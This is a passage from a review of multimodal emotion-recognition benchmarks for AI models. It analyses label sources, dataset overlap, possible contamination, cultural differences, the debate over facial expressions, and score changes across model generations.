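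In the rating task, the models' valence scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 on average and their arousal scores at 0.46. Seven of the eight models had negative correlations on dominance, the lowest being −0.50. Gao and colleagues suspect that the models confused the emotion a picture expresses with the emotion it evokes. For example, a fierce figure looks powerful but makes the viewer feel helpless.

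Unreliable human ratings would push the correlations towards zero, not below it, so the negative correlations must come from some systematic reversal. The wording may also contribute, because the models had to choose between "powerful", "moderate" and "helpless", and people commonly call a disturbing photograph powerful when they mean that it affects them strongly. Asking how much in control the viewer feels would help to separate the two explanations.

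### Feelings that differ between cultures

MultiEmo-Bench collected its answers in English, but some of its pictures require local knowledge to understand. One shows frozen worms with a label that reads "frozen ground cucumber", which is funny only to people who understand the label. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a benchmark built around such differences. It presents the same situations in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili, with 14 possible emotions. Each language has 400 items with a picture and 1,166 with text only. At least five native speakers labelled each item in each language, and the majority answer became the reference label.

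In one of CEDAR's picture items, the reader has just moved to a new city and somebody greets them. The label is happiness in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili but embarrassment in Chinese and Japanese. Other items ask about a person in the picture, such as a teacher about to discuss a student's behaviour, so CEDAR mixes the reader's own reaction with judgements about somebody else.

The table gives accuracy on the picture items. The first column is the score from always answering "contentment", the most common label in every language.

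| Language | Always "contentment" | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.3% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 44.1% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 41.6% |
| Arabic | 29.8% | 45.8% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 36.9% |
| Hindi | 26.8% | 47.7% | 41.7% | 40.8% | 39.1% |
| Swahili | 22.0% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 39.4% |
| Japanese | 27.0% | 29.1% | 34.3% | 33.0% | 32.5% |
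| Chinese | 26.8% | 29.3% | 35.9% | 36.7% | 26.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 41.1%, but on Japanese and Chinese items it barely beat always giving the same answer. The 95% interval on 400 items is about ±5 points, so those two leads could be due to chance. The models chose "contentment" too rarely. Gemini chose it 58% as often as the annotators did, and chose "amusement" three times as often.

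Dai and colleagues conclude that models have not learned non-Western emotional norms well enough. Part of the gap comes from the language of the prompt. Gemma 3 27B got 30.5% of the Japanese picture items right with Japanese prompts, 39.3% with Arabic prompts and 44.1% with English ones. The Japanese labels were the same each time, so the model could predict Japanese reactions better than its score with Japanese prompts suggests.

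The labels may also differ between languages by chance rather than because of culture. If 60% of people in two countries would feel awe at a scene and 40% fear, the majority of a five-person panel would choose fear about 32% of the time. Two such panels would disagree in 43% of cases, even though the populations react identically. When Dai and colleagues had two new annotators per language relabel a sample, agreement on the picture items was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.69 to 0.77, so evenly split opinions may be uncommon. The choice of items adds another uncertainty, because they kept situations for which language models had predicted different emotions in different languages. This favours the cultural differences that models already predict.

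## Where the labels come from and what they can show

Every benchmark score measures agreement with a label. For most of the video benchmarks, other researchers chose that label years earlier for a different purpose and published it with the clip.

### The same clips in several benchmarks

Six of the benchmarks draw on 28 older collections between them. Nine of these collections feed at least two of the six.

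| Collection | MME-Emotion | LISTEN | EmoMM | MIME | MER-UniBench | E3mo-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | yes | yes | | | yes | yes |
| IEMOCAP | yes | yes | | | yes | |
| MOSEI | yes | yes | | | yes | |
| MOSI | yes | | yes | | yes | |
| CH-SIMS v2 | yes | | yes | | yes | |
| CAER | yes | | | yes | | yes |
| DFEW | yes | | | yes | | yes |
| MAFW | yes | | | yes | | yes |
| MER2024 | yes | | | | yes | |
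| Sources that appear only once | MC-EIU, E3, BOLD | CREMA-D, ESD, TESS, SAVEE, RAVDESS, MSP-Podcast, OMGEmotionCh, MUStARD++ | none | FERV39k, social media | MER2023, CH-SIMS, OV-MERD+ | LIRIS-ACCEDE, VideoEmotion, MediaEval, VGGSound |

Because of this overlap, agreement between these benchmarks is weak confirmation of a result. Gemini models had the best recognition scores on MME-Emotion, EmoMM and MIME, but these findings are not independent, because MME-Emotion uses both of EmoMM's sources and three of MIME's. If Gemini's answers happen to match the habits of one collection's annotators, such as calling a tense silence "fear", its score rises on every benchmark that reuses their labels.

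A standard formula shows how much information the overlap costs. If the errors in k results correlate at ρ, the results are worth only

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four benchmarks whose errors correlate at 0.8, an invented figure, are worth 4/3.4, or about 1.2.

This problem even occurs within MER-UniBench, which counts CH-SIMS and its enlarged version, CH-SIMS v2, as two of its nine datasets. Scores on these two correlate at 0.96 across the 19 model set-ups that Lian and colleagues tested, compared with 0.81 for CH-SIMS and MOSI. Language may explain part of the difference, since MOSI is in English.

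Disagreement between benchmarks is more informative when they share clips. MER-UniBench and MME-Emotion have six collections in common, but the three models tested on both rank in opposite orders. On MER-UniBench, AffectGPT scored 74.8, Emotion-LLaMA 64.2 and Video-LLaVA 44.4. Their recognition scores on MME-Emotion were 11.9, 25.1 and 25.8. The choice of clips can explain little of this reversal, so most of it must come from the question format, the scoring rule and the inputs.

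*E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reuses existing clips but replaces their labels. Qwen3-VL described the visuals and Audio Flamingo 3 described the sound. GPT-5.4 identified conflicts between the two descriptions, both models analysed the clips again, and GPT-5.4 then listed the emotions for people to check. The new labels make this benchmark a more independent check on the older ones. But for most of the videos, the team kept a clip only if the models had produced enough emotion words for it, which may favour clips that are easy for models to describe.

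Few benchmarks have new labels made only by people. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists who labelled 12 evaluation benchmarks. Models did part of the labelling for seven of them and led it for four of those seven. People alone labelled the other five, but three of these, including MER-UniBench, consist of older datasets. The other two are EEmo-Bench and Hi-EF, which is about predicting future emotions.

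### Whether models have seen the answers

Zhang and colleagues took the clips for MME-Emotion only from test sets. This helps keep the clips out of a model's training data if the developer trains on the official training sets, but not if the developer collects everything on the web.

Low scores limit how much a model can have memorised. If it has memorised a share c of the clips and gets a share a of the others right, its accuracy is

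accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.3% on MME-Emotion. If it would get at least 20% of unfamiliar clips right, it can have memorised at most 24% of the benchmark. But memorising even 5% of the clips would raise an accuracy of 30% to 33.5%, which could change a ranking because many models on that leaderboard are less than 3.5 points apart.

Benchmarks built from television shows are also open to a subtler form of leakage. A model that recognises a scene from *Friends* may have learned from an episode summary why a character is upset, even if MELD's labels were not in its training data.

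Specialised emotion models pose another problem because their developers often train them on data closely related to the test data. MMEVerse, the training collection from Peng and colleagues, shares eleven sources with MME-Emotion. Even if a model trained on MMEVerse has seen none of the test clips, it learns how the same annotators use their labels. It may also learn individual faces and voices, since MELD has the same main cast throughout.

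Emotion-LLaMA learned from descriptions of clips in MER2023, a Chinese film and television collection that is also one of the nine datasets in MER-UniBench. It beat every general model on all five Chinese datasets, by 2 to 8 points. On each of the four English datasets, at least one general model beat it, and on MOSI it trailed SALMONN by 15 points. Its familiarity with the programmes and labels could explain this pattern, but so could better knowledge of how Chinese speakers express emotion.

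AffectGPT's training data may also carry information about the labels, because Lian and colleagues filtered it with classifiers trained on human labels. Each filter helped most on its own task. Filtering with the emotion classifiers raised AffectGPT's score by 5.1 points on basic emotions and 3.7 on sentiment, while filtering with the sentiment classifiers raised it by 3.6 points on basic emotions and 6.0 on sentiment. If the classifiers were trained on datasets that are also in the benchmark, some of that gain reflects the annotators' habits.

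None of the six benchmark papers seems to report a direct test for contamination. AffectGPT leads on MER-UniBench but did no better than guessing on E3mo-Bench, which indirectly suggests that its lead depends on familiar conditions. This isn't a contamination test, because the inputs and the form of the question also changed. A better test would compare a model's accuracy on the old clips with its accuracy on new clips labelled by the same procedure. Researchers could also give a model the file number of a MELD clip and ask for the published label.

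### Whether a face reveals a feeling

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals about emotion. The common view, which Ekman did most to establish, is that each basic emotion has a characteristic expression that people everywhere make and recognise.

In their 2019 review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues examined this view by asking whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But people also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl when they are concentrating or confused.

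An invented example shows why both problems matter. Suppose people are angry in 100 of 1,000 clips, and they scowl in 30 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900. A program that labels every scowl as anger is right about only 30 of the 75 scowls, or 40%.

In a 2021 meta-analysis of the six basic emotions, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found that people showed the full predicted facial expression in about 13% of the cases where they felt the emotion, and at least part of it in about 23%. The strength of a reported feeling correlated with the expression at about 0.30 on average.

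Ekman explains missing expressions by display rules, the social conventions about when to hide a feeling. An absent scowl therefore doesn't prove that anger has no natural expression. In a survey he published in 2016, about 80% of the emotion researchers who replied saw compelling evidence for universal signals in the face or voice. Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and others argue that expressions combine the face, voice, gaze and posture over time, so studies of still, posed faces understate them.

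The largest study on their side is Cowen, Keltner and colleagues' 2021 paper in *Nature*. They trained a neural network to recognise 16 kinds of facial expression and ran it on six million videos from 144 countries. The expressions tended to occur in similar contexts around the world, such as weddings or sports, and about 70% of these associations held across twelve regions. But the network learned the expressions from the judgements of English-speaking raters in India. The study therefore shows that faces which look triumphant to those raters, for example, appear in similar contexts, but not what the people in the videos felt.

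This dispute matters more for how people use the scores than for the scores themselves. A benchmark needs observers to agree on what a face conveys, and they can agree even when they are wrong about what the person feels. But Barrett and her colleagues also found that observers agree less when they name an emotion freely than when they choose from a short list, so labels chosen from a list partly reflect the options on it.

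Selecting clips on which annotators agree also makes the task look less ambiguous than it is. For example, a test on DFEW's single-label clips leaves out the quarter of the collection on which annotators agreed least.

### Acted and spontaneous emotion

Most clips with emotion labels show actors. Peng and colleagues give the origin of each collection in MMEVerse, and about 84% of the clips they list with named emotions come from films, television series or actors in a laboratory. The rest come from E3, a collection of videos that people recorded from their own point of view. The speakers in MOSI and MOSEI aren't actors, but MMEVerse uses those collections only for sentiment. MOSEI has labels for named emotions too, though.

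Much of the "in the wild" footage in MME-Emotion comes from films and television, so it shows actors. Models averaged about nine points higher on this footage than on laboratory recordings, but the difference is mostly between professional acting for an audience and scripted or improvised acting in a laboratory. It is weak evidence of how models would do with people who aren't performing.

The neutral sentences in LISTEN are acted too, and Chen and colleagues mixed acted and spontaneous recordings in the matching condition. Separate results for the two kinds of recording would show whether models do worse on spontaneous speech.

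In the VoxEmo comparison, specialised recognisers did better on ESD and CREMA-D, in which speakers read fixed sentences, than on IEMOCAP's scripted and improvised conversations, even though the IEMOCAP test had fewer labels to choose from. Improvised emotion is probably subtler, but differences in recording quality and annotation could also explain the gap.

Skilled actors don't always use stereotyped expressions, however. In a 2021 study in *Nature Communications*, Tuan Le Mau, Barrett and colleagues analysed photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors' faces varied widely within each emotion, and only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent expressions. When raters saw a photograph together with its scenario, the scenario influenced their judgement more than the face did.

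Lian and colleagues gave AffectGPT sound and text along with either whole frames or only the speaker's face. It scored 73.4 with the whole frames and 74.8 with the face alone. They infer that current datasets focus on people and convey little emotion through the surroundings. If so, a model could score well on MER-UniBench without being able to use a situation to interpret an ambiguous face.

### What a correct answer means

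When the label is an observer's judgement, the correct answer is the one that most of a particular panel chose. Their choice depended on the options listed and on what they could see and hear. Annotators disagree about many clips and pictures, so the label also depended on who was on the panel.

A model can match observers well and still be wrong about the person in the clip. The actors in IEMOCAP agreed with the observers' majority label only 60% of the time, so a model that always gave that label would match the actors equally often. A model that gave the majority label on 80% of the clips would match the actors on about half, if its errors were unrelated to the actors' choices.

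Observers' judgements are the right standard for some uses, such as finding tense scenes in a film archive, but a poor one for judging whether a job applicant is nervous. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals cite the limited reliability, specificity and generalisability of such systems, the same weaknesses that Barrett and her colleagues described.

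Human scores show how much of a model's shortfall comes from the labels. The clearest figures on video are for Hu and colleagues' EmoBench-M, which draws its clips from eleven public datasets. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) reports that people scored about 73 out of 100 and the best of 19 models about 62. The model lost about 38 points and people lost about 27, so about 11 points of the shortfall were specific to the model. People and the model may have failed on different clips, because a model could miss obvious expressions and still guess well on ambiguous ones.

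### Newer models and real use

The benchmark papers lag well behind the models on sale. The newest models in each of the six are:

- **MER-UniBench:** specialised and open models such as AffectGPT, with no closed commercial model in the main comparison.
- **MME-Emotion:** Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **LISTEN:** Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni.
- **EmoMM:** Gemini 3 Pro.
- **E3mo-Bench:** GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.
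- **MIME:** Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano.

None of the six papers covers Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Several benchmarks tested an earlier model and its successor under the same conditions, which gives some idea of how fast scores rise.

| Benchmark and measure | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME-Emotion, recognition | GPT-4o, 27.8 | GPT-4.1, 28.8 | +1.0 |
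| MME-Emotion, recognition | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 36.3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 34.7 | −1.6 |
| MME-Emotion, recognition | Qwen2-VL-72B, 31.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 31.3 | +0.2 |
| LISTEN, average of tests with audio | Qwen2.5-Omni, 32.8 | Qwen3-Omni, 33.9 | +1.1 |
| MIME, F1 | GPT-5 nano, 27.0 | GPT-5.4 nano, 26.2 | −0.8 |
| E3mo-Bench, evoked, fixed answers | Qwen2.5-Omni, 55.6 | Qwen3-Omni, 60.1 | +4.5 |
| E3mo-Bench, expressed, fixed answers | Qwen2.5-Omni, 55.0 | Qwen3-Omni, 61.4 | +6.4 |

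In five of the seven comparisons, the score changed by less than two points. Qwen3-Omni improved more on E3mo-Bench, but it is about four times the size of Qwen2.5-Omni. By contrast, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 75.7 for reasoning on MME-Emotion and its predecessor 10.5, mainly because the newer model explained its answers. General progress therefore did not reliably improve emotion recognition in these generations. Zhang, Wu and colleagues similarly report in their survey that general models given no examples often do worse on emotion than on other multimodal tasks.

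The small changes may also reflect the tests. MME-Emotion gave the GPT and Gemini models no sound, so it could not have measured a successor's better understanding of audio. In the study of 92 speech tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher when given the original recordings. This suggests that newer models may do much better with the full signal, so the late-2026 models could score well above these figures.

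New reasoning scores for MME-Emotion can be difficult to add to an old leaderboard, because they may have to come from a different judge model, as they did in *MER-R1*. Recognition scores are easier to compare, because the judge only has to match a predicted label to the reference.

The benchmark papers don't test whether a higher score predicts better results in real use. Wu and colleagues note that earlier specialised networks with stronger benchmark results were not necessarily flexible or context-aware. MER-UniBench and MME-Emotion ranked three models in opposite orders on largely shared collections, so neither score is a safe guide to performance on a customer's phone calls.

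Real use also requires more than labelling an emotion. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* points out that models in EmoBench-M usually answer once per prompt, even when the clip contains several turns, so the benchmark can't show whether a model adapts after misreading someone's mood. Mangla's phone-call study came closer to real use. Even the leading systems in that study often recognised a caller's quieter emotions but still responded to the words instead.

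A direct test would have the benchmarked models handle real conversations and compare their benchmark ranks with outcomes, such as whether callers got the help they needed. It would need many models, because two unrelated rankings of only five models match perfectly one time in 120 and agree fairly closely much more often.
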